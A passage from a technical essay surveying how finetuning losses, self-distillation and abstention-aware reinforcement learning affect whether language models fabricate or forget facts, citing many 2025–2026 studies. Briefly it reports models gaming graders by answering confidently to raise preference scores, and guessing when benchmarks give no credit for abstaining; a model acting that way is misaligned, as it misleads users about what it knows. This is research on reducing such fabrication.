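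The guarantee is not useful for unknown facts, because all the labels are correct, so τ is zero and the noisy and clean data are the same. Treating the answers as noise relative to the model does not make the proof apply, because the proof assumes that each input has a true label that the noise has hidden. The extensions to non-uniform noise also require that the best classifier make no errors on clean data, but in the earlier example with four towns, the best guess is wrong 60 percent of the time.

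In that example, a model trained with these losses would learn to give each town a probability proportional to s^(1/(1 − a)), where s is the town's share of the people, because this minimizes the average loss.

| Loss | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (a near 0) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Mean absolute error (a = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

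A model that fully minimized the mean absolute error would place everyone in town A with complete certainty. It would be right more often than a model that samples from the cross-entropy probabilities, but you could no longer tell from its confidence that it was guessing.

### How hard an unknown answer pulls

Finetuning rarely reaches that minimum, and early in training these losses mainly affect which targets the model learns first. The slope of the loss is −pᵃ⁻¹, and raising the target's score by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives the force with which training raises the score:

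pull = pᵃ (1 − p)

| Probability of the target | Cross-entropy | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

With a = 1, a familiar answer such as "Ernest Holmes" influences training about 90 times as much as an unfamiliar one such as "Hubbard County", which has almost no effect.

The pull is still slightly above zero, and it grows as the target becomes more probable. If training changes only the target's score, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 130 times as long with a = 1 as with cross-entropy. The loss therefore delays memorization, as early stopping does, but it acts on each token separately. It also delays learning anything else to which the model assigns low probability, including an unfamiliar answer format.

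### Where it pays to trust the model

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this family on eight models and 27 benchmarks. They expected the best loss to depend on how well pretraining had prepared the model for the task, which they measured by the average probability of the target tokens before finetuning. That average was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical reasoning, and close to zero for puzzles about reading words drawn in large letters made of smaller characters. The table gives average scores for two models on each task.

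| Task | Model | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Word puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Word puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Compared with cross-entropy, the loss 1 − p did much better in mathematics, better in programming, and about equally well in medicine. It did worse on instructions in languages such as Telugu and Yoruba, of which the models had seen little, and failed completely on the puzzles. On general instructions, the result depended on model size. Judges preferred the model trained with 1 − p in 41 percent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50 percent at 7 billion and 58 percent at 14 billion.

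To find out why cross-entropy did badly in mathematics, Li and colleagues trained with it again but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. This worked about as well as the 1 − p loss. For one of the models, training on only the most probable tenth of the tokens gave the best results, and the least probable tenth caused most of the harm. They conclude that improbable tokens act mainly as noise when the model is already strong. However, improbable tokens in a worked solution are often arbitrary choices of wording or method and seldom facts that the model lacks.

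The main tests score final answers to problems and do not measure whether a model invents facts or forgets ones it knew. By Li and colleagues' measure, the birthplaces of obscure people would fall at the weak end of the scale, along with the puzzles, where models trained with the 1 − p loss learned nothing. Learning nothing is a failure if the aim is to teach the model something new, but it may be what the developer wants if the aim is to keep the model from memorizing unknown answers.

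In a smaller experiment, closer to factual knowledge, Li and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 5,000 multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, which the model could already answer with over 80 percent accuracy. Training on correct labels raised accuracy to 95.0 percent with cross-entropy and 93.4 percent with 1 − p. When they made some of the labels wrong, accuracy with cross-entropy fell to 27.0 percent, close to guessing among four options, while accuracy with 1 − p still reached 91.6 percent.

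They describe the added errors as small, so the collapse under cross-entropy is surprisingly large. In the study of noisy finetuning data described earlier, 40 percent wrong targets did far less damage to a 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, the experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of the robust loss. With correct labels, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 91.0 percent with cross-entropy but 86.2 percent with 1 − p, presumably because the robust loss also reduced the influence of correct answers the model did not expect.

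### Unpredictable text in agent logs

Product identifiers on a shopping site are a clearer case of correct targets that a model cannot infer. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered them in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, where they used reinforcement learning to train small models as agents. The models learned to shop on a simulated website, WebShop, and to do household tasks in a text-based environment, ALFWorld. Each model also had to predict the text that the environment would show after its next action.

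Much of this text is predictable, but a page of search results also contains brand names and strings of random letters and digits. To keep the model from memorizing the details of a particular page, Lu and colleagues used the loss 1 − p for this additional task and dropped any token once its probability exceeded 0.2. They examined 1,000 of the tokens to which one model gave the lowest probabilities. About 81 percent were surface details, mostly product identifiers, and 0.2 percent carried information essential to the task.

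| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Success on ALFWorld (percent) | Success on WebShop (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With prediction, clipped 1 − p loss | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With prediction, cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| With random tokens as the text to predict, clipped 1 − p loss | 69.8 | 60.8 |

An agent trained to predict its environment with cross-entropy did worse than one not trained to predict it. The same training helped when it used the clipped loss, and even random-token targets then did almost no damage. This is good evidence that correct but unpredictable targets can act as noise and that a noise-robust loss can prevent the harm.

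It is only indirect evidence about facts, because the model can succeed at these tasks without recalling anything about the world. The harm may also have come from competition with the reward signal, since both losses update the same parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' model, trained with cross-entropy alone, memorized the countries of a million random identifiers and kept nearly all its known facts.

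### Softer labels

Label smoothing is a more common way to discourage overconfidence. It gives the target a probability of 1 − β instead of 1 and spreads the remaining β evenly over the vocabulary. On average, this is the same as adding uniform label noise at a rate of about β. The pull on the target becomes roughly 1 − β − p, where p is the model's probability for the target. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the pull is about 0.9, compared with 0.999 without smoothing, so smoothing hardly weakens the pull of an unknown answer at first. Its main effect comes later, because the pull disappears once p reaches about 0.9.

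*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing helps models stay calibrated after supervised finetuning, although it appears ineffective in models with large vocabularies and small internal vectors. A better-calibrated model's confidence would better indicate when an answer is a guess, but the model could still give that answer.

The softer labels can also come from a larger model. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) finetuned three models on general instructions, with an added loss term that pulled each model's probabilities toward those of a larger model from the same family. They then tested how consistent the models' summaries of news articles were with the originals. On one set of BBC articles, the share of consistent summaries rose from 73.8 to 76.2 percent for Llama-2-7B, from 79.2 to 80.9 for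 Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.0 to 77.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. A second measure of hallucination got slightly worse for Llama-2-7B.

These gains are small, and summarizing a supplied article does not test recall from memory. The method may also fail to help with unknown facts. A larger model may have learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County and give that answer nearly all the probability. Its soft label would then be almost the same as the original, so the smaller model would still be trained on a fact it had not learned. To reflect the smaller model's knowledge, the softer labels would have to come from that model itself.

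### Masking and penalizing factual claims

A developer can also remove improbable tokens from the loss altogether, as Li and colleagues did with their cutoff of 0.2. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) proposes doing this to reduce forgetting in general. An instruction-tuned model computes the perplexity of each target token (1 divided by the token's probability), and training skips the tokens above a threshold. A threshold of 5, for example, would exclude tokens with a probability below 0.2. The proposal came from the observation that models often do well when trained on their own output, which consists largely of tokens to which they already assign high probability.

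Masking by probability alone also removes unusual wording. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to act only on the parts of a response that state facts. Their method works in four steps:

1. Split each training response into small factual claims and mark the tokens that express them.
2. Give each sentence a risk score r between 0 and 1 according to how weakly supported its claims are. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on the higher score.
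3. Check that the target is the model's most probable next token, and that it would remain so if its probability were multiplied by 1 − r.
4. If both conditions hold, add a penalty of −r log(1 − p), multiplied by a constant λ, to the usual cross-entropy.

The penalty grows as the model becomes more confident in a risky claim, which is almost the opposite of how the loss 1 − p works. An unknown answer with a probability of 0.001 still gets the full cross-entropy gradient, and the penalty applies only once the model ranks that answer highest. Oddly, the third step also means that a claim with the maximum risk of 1 never receives the penalty, because multiplying its probability by zero would always make another token more probable.

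Xu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary finetuning on three models. Their factual score averages accuracy on two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with a measure of whether text agrees with a reference.

| Model | Factual score, ordinary finetuning | Factual score, PRISM | General score, ordinary finetuning | General score, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
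| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 48.0 |

The improvement on Qwen3-4B may be due to chance. It appeared with λ = 0.1, but two of the other three values that Xu and colleagues tried gave a lower factual score than ordinary finetuning. Masking factual claims without the penalty gave 73.8, so masking alone did not help on this model.

They also tested SEAL, which adds a special token that the model can use to reject a target, much like the abstain class used against wrong labels. It raised the factual score of Qwen3-8B to 75.0, lowered that of Qwen3-4B to 73.0 and left that of Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged. The models answered the trivia questions with five retrieved passages in the prompt, so none of these results shows whether the methods reduce fabrication from memory.

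### Staying close to an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy directly on factual forgetting. In self-distillation, the softer labels come from an earlier copy of the model being trained. They first finetuned the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

loss = −log q(target) + λ D(t ‖ q),

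where q stands for the model's probabilities, t for those of the frozen copy, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. They set λ to 1 and compared the two distributions at a temperature of 0.5, which gives more weight to the most probable answers.

With self-distillation, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 2 points of accuracy on known facts outside the training set, down from about 15, and still learned nearly all the new facts. The table compares this with other ways of restricting the same model, with each method at its best setting.

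| Method | Accuracy on other known facts (percent) | New facts learned (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from the earlier parameters | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA with rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Known facts only | 95.8 | None in the data |

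Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to a parameter according to its estimated importance for the old facts. A stronger version kept accuracy on known facts at 86.9 percent, but the model learned only 44.4 percent of the new ones. Self-distillation also worked in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy ended at about 95 percent, compared with about 85 percent after ordinary finetuning.

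When Kaplan and colleagues used the model from before any finetuning as the copy, the trained model learned new facts more slowly and scored lower on known ones, probably because the copy had not learned the format. Copies from later epochs protected known facts less well because they had already begun to drift.

### Why this fits interference better than noise

A remedy for label noise is supposed to keep the model from fitting the noisy labels. Self-distillation prevented most of the harm even though the model still fit almost all the unknown answers. If memorizing unpredictable answers were harmful in itself, most of the harm should have remained.

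Interference offers an explanation of how the method works. In the earlier example, the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece after first giving Greece a probability of 1 percent and Italy 30 percent. If we ignore the temperature, the combined loss with λ = 1 is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the new label and the copy's prediction. Greece ends at about 50 percent and Italy at 15 percent, so Greece becomes the model's answer but Italy stays plausible.

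Moving from the old probabilities to these raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by about 4.6, whereas ordinary training to 99 percent certainty would raise it by about 9.2. In the simplified memory model, a similar place such as Milan, with an overlap of 0.7, receives 0.7 times the change, so Greece gains about 3.2 points on Italy for Milan instead of 6.4.

Two further experiments, each using 10,000 invented places with realistic names, support this explanation. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues penalized distance from the earlier parameters, matching the strength of this penalty to that of self-distillation. Accuracy still fell by about 10 points, as it did with ordinary finetuning. In the second, they applied the self-distillation penalty to only 76 tokens at each position, or 0.05 percent of the vocabulary. Accuracy fell by about 3 points when these were the copy's most probable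 tokens and by about 10 when they were random. Preserving the balance among plausible answers therefore protected the known facts, as expected if interference disrupts that balance.

A version of the noise account can still explain some of this. A label halfway between the given answer and the model's own guess is a mild form of label correction. The harm might then come from making the model certain of answers it cannot predict, rather than from teaching it to give them. Label smoothing with β = 0.5 could help separate the two explanations, because it would also limit the target probability of the new answer to about 50 percent but would spread the rest over the whole vocabulary. If the model retained known facts equally well, reduced certainty would be enough to explain the benefit.

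### Training only part of the network

Freezing part of the network is simpler when a developer does not want the model to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers, or only parts of these layers, and froze the rest.

| Parts trained | Accuracy on other known facts (percent) | New facts learned (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |
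| Second matrix of each feed-forward layer | 91.8 | 8.6 |
| First matrices of each feed-forward layer | 88.3 | 24.2 |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 78.2 | 94.1 |
| Everything | 78.0 | 94.6 |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format and answered 94.6 percent of the known training questions, but it learned almost none of the new facts. In the table, accuracy on known facts falls as the model learns more new ones. This pattern fits both accounts, since a model that learns no new facts neither memorizes noise nor disturbs its stored facts.

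The results are evidence about where the damage occurs. Ghosal and colleagues' theory attributes lost facts to changes in attention, and Dang and colleagues reduced the losses by limiting changes in the attention layers. But in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward layers caused the full loss, so the loss did not require changes to the attention layers. This fits better with the study of a small transformer trained on invented biographies, which also found the main damage in the feed-forward layers.

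The rule may not carry over to larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting. To prevent it, Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the four matrices in each attention layer. Larger attention layers apparently have enough capacity to learn new facts by themselves.

### Ordinary instruction data

To test the remedies on more typical data, Kaplan and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Another language model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote short questions about them. The researchers tested Qwen on 229 held-out questions from this set that it had reliably answered before finetuning. They measured the quality of Qwen's responses after four epochs by how often a judge preferred them to Alpaca's reference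 responses on 200 instructions.

| Training | Responses preferred (percent) | Known facts correct at the end (percent) | Change from the peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 38.8 | 82.0 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary finetuning | 50.5 | 79.5 | −7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | −1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | −0.9 |

Both remedies preserved more facts than ordinary finetuning, and self-distillation did so without lowering response quality. Its settings were the same as before, and the training used only the raw Alpaca data. Unlike filtering or relabelling, self-distillation does not require a developer to work out which facts the model knows.

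Self-distillation finished only 13 correct answers ahead of ordinary finetuning, which finished only six behind the untrained model. The preference scores vary by 1 or 2 points between runs, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead may be due to chance. All three declines in the table are measured from a peak of 86.9 percent, which ordinary finetuning itself reached after three epochs. Stopping then would have preserved known facts at least as well as either remedy, though the best responses came one epoch later.

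These trials measure factual forgetting, not fabrication. Self-distillation might even preserve a tendency to make up answers, because the frozen copy has already learned to answer every question in its training data. Asked for an obscure person's birthplace, the copy would spread its probability over plausible towns and put almost none on "I don't know". The penalty would discourage the model from departing from those probabilities.

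## Trials of preference and reward training for factuality

Schulman and Goldberg proposed a more radical change, replacing answers for the model to copy with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scorer rates them. Goldberg uses the term for any training guided by an outside score, whatever the algorithm. The developer doesn't need to know which facts the model has learned, because training can reward only answers the model itself produced.

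Goldberg considered two other arguments for reinforcement learning. The first is that a question has many good answers and SFT penalizes all but one, which he found unconvincing because SFT works well in practice. The second is that a model trained on demonstrations sees only correct answers, while scoring also tells it when its answers are wrong. His main argument builds on the second. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so a model that keeps inventing them will get low scores and should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain.

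### How a reward acts on an unknown answer

Suppose the model gives answer y a probability p(y) and the scorer gives it a reward r(y). Training to increase the average reward changes the score of each answer with a force of

pull = p(y) × [r(y) − average reward].

If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, the average reward is p, the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The gradient of this average with respect to that answer's logit is p(1 − p), so an answer the model doesn't know, with p near 0, has almost no influence on training. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore follows the same gradient as training with the noise-robust loss 1 − p, which label-noise researchers recommend.

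In practice the model learns from the answers it samples, so an answer it never produces has no effect. Eight samples per question would include an answer with a probability of 0.001 less than 1 percent of the time. But some unknown answers are easy to guess. In the example with four towns, eight samples would include even town D, with its probability of 0.1, about 57 percent of the time. The reward would then reinforce a lucky guess, and the model could memorize it over repeated passes. Reinforcement learning therefore avoids unknown targets only when the model is unlikely to guess them.

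Abstention has the same difficulty because, as Goldberg points out, a model that never writes "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it. He suggests first using supervised training to make the model abstain occasionally, then using a reward that is high for right answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for wrong answers. He warns that these rewards are hard to balance.

### When guessing pays

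Kalai and colleagues show why the balance matters. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, with 0 for abstaining. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

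A model might guess that a person was born in town A, with a 40 percent chance of being right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guess earns 0.4 points on average. If t is 0.25, the penalty is a third of a point and the guess still earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. If t is 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the guess loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the guess loses 5 points on average.

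The main concern in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is published benchmarks, since developers tune models to do well on them. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate such a reply below a fair answer that contained a fabrication. The paper suggests adding a confidence threshold for answering, t, to the instructions of existing benchmarks, then checking whether the model abstains more often as t rises.

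The same arithmetic applies to rewards during training, and Kang and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 7B. They first used supervised training to make the models abstain on 40 or 50 percent of questions, much as Goldberg had suggested, so that there would be some abstentions to reward. They then gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A blind guess among MMLU's four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining in the first version and worse in the second. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward moved toward random guessing and the other toward abstaining. The results on TriviaQA were similar.

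### Right, wrong and declined answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tried this on newer models and compared it with supervised methods. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50 percent. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the others:

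advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so the advantage is about 1.5 for a right answer, 0.3 for an abstention and −0.9 for a wrong answer. Abstentions become more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. With a binary reward, which gives −1 for abstentions too, abstentions and wrong answers would both have an advantage of about −0.6.

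The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering from memory, without retrieved documents.

| Training | Right (percent) | Wrong (percent) | Declined (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
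| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The last model gave almost as many right answers as the untrained one and less than half as many wrong ones. Compared with the binary reward, it avoided about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7 to 18.6 percent, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent. It declined 68.5 percent of the questions.

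The model trained with the binary reward is the most informative comparison for the argument about unknown targets. It too learned only from its own answers, yet it guessed on every question and was wrong more often than before training. Goldberg expected low scores to discourage made-up answers over time. But when all eight answers to a question are wrong, they all receive −1, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. From questions it sometimes gets right, it still learns that answering brings more reward than abstaining. So removing unknown targets is not enough to prevent fabrication, and the scorer also has to rate "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

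The poor result for SFT probably has more than one cause. Wei and colleagues attribute it to training on answers the model does not know, which would strongly support the original conjecture. SFT also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 83.0 to 16.3 percent. Missing facts cannot explain that drop, but training on bare answers may have stopped the model from working through problems before answering. Comparing the two rewards is fairer because they differ only in how they score abstentions.

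The mathematics problems also tested whether the models had learned when to abstain. The model trained with "I don't know" labels declined 91.3 percent of the problems, although the untrained model could solve most of them. The model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining declined 2.7 percent and solved 84.6 percent.

When the models could read retrieved documents, the same reward reduced Llama's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5 to 19.4 percent. Right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent and abstentions from 7.7 to 24.0 percent. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining in this setting. If abstaining earns a reward of a, a model that maximizes its expected reward should answer only if its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2.

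| Reward for abstaining | Threshold (percent) | Right (percent) | Wrong (percent) | Declined (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model became more cautious at higher thresholds, as expected from the arithmetic. Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 percent removed about seven wrong answers for each right one, but raising it from 50 to 75 percent removed more right answers than wrong ones.

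Wei and colleagues also tried giving the full reward for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This slightly worsened the results on CRAG, with 21.9 percent of answers wrong and 54.6 percent right. They suspect the labels go out of date as the model learns, which is one of the problems Zhu and colleagues identified with relabelling. The plain reward avoids this problem because each new group of samples reflects what the model can currently answer.

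Wrong answers on CRAG fell by 24 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by 9 points in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which made fewer errors to begin with.

Other methods reward a model for stating how confident it is. Wei and colleagues describe one called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the guess of town A, an honest confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16 on average, while a confidence of 0.97 earns about −0.16. The model does best by reporting its true chance of being right, but it still gives an answer every time. A user would see a probably wrong birthplace with a warning attached.

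### When the scorer doesn't know

In these short-answer trials, the scorer compared the model's answer with a reference answer. A biography or an essay usually has no single reference, so developers often train a reward model to predict the score, and this second model also has gaps in its knowledge.

Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. The unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers for the first model and all incorrect answers for the second. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model tended to score every answer as correct, including wrong ones, and the second tended to score every answer as incorrect. Reward models evidently develop default scores for unfamiliar answers in the same way that question-answering models develop default responses.

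Training a reward model to label a claim "correct" when it cannot check the claim poses the same problem as finetuning a language model on an unknown fact. Kang and colleagues argued that approving false claims does more damage than rejecting true ones, because it rewards the language model for inventing details. They therefore wanted a "conservative" reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar claims.

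They used Llama 2 7B both as the base of the reward model and to write its training texts. When Llama 2 7B writes about an unfamiliar subject, most of its claims are false, so the reward model trains on mostly low scores for such material. The standard reward model also started from Llama 2 7B but trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which contain many true claims outside Llama 2 7B's knowledge. Both reward models used the same prompts and 10,000 labeled examples, with 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, supplied the labels but was too slow to score every answer during reinforcement learning.

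If the scores are accurate, including a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim has more than a 60 percent chance of being true. Kang and colleagues used each reward model to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of books and films.

| Training | True claims in biographies (percent) | True claims in plot summaries (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Wikipedia sentences | 47 | 45 |
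| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53 | 54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64 | 80 |

The conservative version produced at least as many true claims as SFT and far fewer false ones, so its gain in accuracy did not come simply from saying less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and his owner, Jimmy. The conservative version called it a series of short films with puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

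Some of the improvement may have come from training the reward model on texts by Llama, which resemble the texts it will have to score, since a reward model generally works better on familiar kinds of writing. However, Kang and colleagues found that the standard reward model increasingly overrated texts as the subjects became less familiar, as their explanation predicts. Training a reward model on GPT-3.5's texts after removing the true claims Llama could not verify would separate the two effects.

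Scoring correct answers too low can also ruin a model. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, Llama declined about 96 percent of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. The check presumably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so abstaining almost always looked like the better choice. Such mistakes are label noise in the ordinary sense, since the score is wrong.

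Preference training relies on people's choices between responses, and people cannot always tell which response is true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A language model can then raise its score by answering confidently about facts it hasn't learned.

Some preference methods also learn from a fixed set of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response wasn't written by the model being trained, it may contain facts the model doesn't know. In Lin and colleagues' FLAME trials, texts based on retrieved documents harmed factuality more when used for preference training than for SFT.

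Wei and colleagues compared DPO with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, on Llama with retrieved documents. Averaged over the four question sets, 51.1 percent of answers were wrong after DPO, compared with 54.1 percent before training and 18.8 percent after TruthRL. Collecting new responses and repeating DPO reduced wrong answers to 31.7 percent by the third round, but the rate rose to 42.8 percent in the fourth. The fixed preference pairs included "I don't know" as the preferred response to questions beyond the model's knowledge, so a lack of abstention examples doesn't fully explain DPO's weak result. Scoring new answers throughout training also seems to matter.

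### The InstructGPT objection

One of Goldberg's readers raised the InstructGPT results from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of responses, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, the base model, but the SFT version did so even less often. This comparison is a weak test of Goldberg's argument because the prompts supplied the facts and SFT reportedly had the advantage only in the largest model.

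The same paper reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions come without a supplied text. The table shows the percentage of answers that automatic judges rated both true and informative.

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
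| Reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

Reinforcement learning did better than SFT at every model size, though only slightly for the smallest model when training mixed in pretraining text, as it did for InstructGPT. The largest SFT model gave true answers to 51.5 percent of the questions, and about a quarter of all its answers were true but uninformative.

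TruthfulQA doesn't settle the dispute either, because avoiding a popular myth is different from admitting ignorance about an obscure person. The reward also predicted which response people would prefer, without a separate check of the facts. The objection therefore refutes the broad claims that SFT always increases hallucination and that any reinforcement learning reduces it. It doesn't refute the narrower claim, supported by the later trials, that a factual reward with credit for abstaining reduces fabrication.

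OpenAI also continued supervised training for much longer than early stopping would have allowed. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after one epoch, but OpenAI trained for 16 because human preference ratings of the responses kept improving. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts cause most of their harm late in training, so a developer who relies on such ratings may train well past the safest point.

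### Imitating a noisy expert

On-policy distillation combines imitation with the model's own writing. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model shows what it would have written at each token. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer a theory of why this often works better than SFT, based on noise in the teacher's output. At each step, their noisy expert follows

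π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν,

where π* is the clean expert, ν is a source of errors and η is the error rate.

If a teacher makes an error at 5 percent of tokens, a 100-token response has only a 0.6 percent chance of containing no errors. In SFT, the student learns from complete responses, most of which continue from an earlier mistake, so they rarely show what the clean expert would do late in a good response. In the worst case, the number of examples the student needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the error rate per token and H is the response length in tokens. In this example, the factor is about 190.

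In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own text and the teacher gives guidance on each token, so an error in the guidance on one token does not corrupt the text that follows. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the corresponding factor becomes (1 − η)^−2, or about 1.1, regardless of length. The proof requires a condition on the errors, which is always met when the clean expert always responds the same way to the same situation. The factor describes how well agreement with the noisy teacher translates into agreement with the clean one, and their practical algorithms can still need more data for longer responses.

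They tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with written intermediate steps. The teacher had a 20 percent chance of an error at each token, and everything after its first error was random. SFT and standard on-policy distillation both failed after more than a million interactions with the teacher. A version that had the student always write its most probable token learned the task perfectly. With a teacher that made no errors, most methods worked and SFT learned fastest.

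This noise has little in common with an unknown fact. Random errors vary, so a student can identify the right action by consulting the teacher often enough. Asking an unknown question again doesn't help in this way, because the correct answer stays the same and gives the student nothing new to average. The theory also assumes that the student could in principle reproduce the clean expert's behavior, but a student without the fact can do so only by memorizing it.

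Sriraman and colleagues distinguish noisy experts from "misspecified" ones, whose behavior the student cannot represent. One of their examples is a human demonstrator who can sense more than the robot learning from the demonstration. This is Gao's better-informed demonstrator, and it is much closer to the problem of unknown facts than a noisy expert is.

On-policy distillation could even reintroduce that problem, because the student writes the words leading up to a fact but the teacher still supplies the fact itself. Suppose the student writes "Benedict is in" and the teacher gives nearly all its probability to "Hubbard". If training minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(teacher ‖ student), it raises that token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, just as SFT would. That difference is about 0.999 if the student starts at 0.001. The reverse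 divergence, D(student ‖ teacher), weights each token by the student's own probability, so the updates start much smaller, but the student still matches the teacher if training continues long enough.
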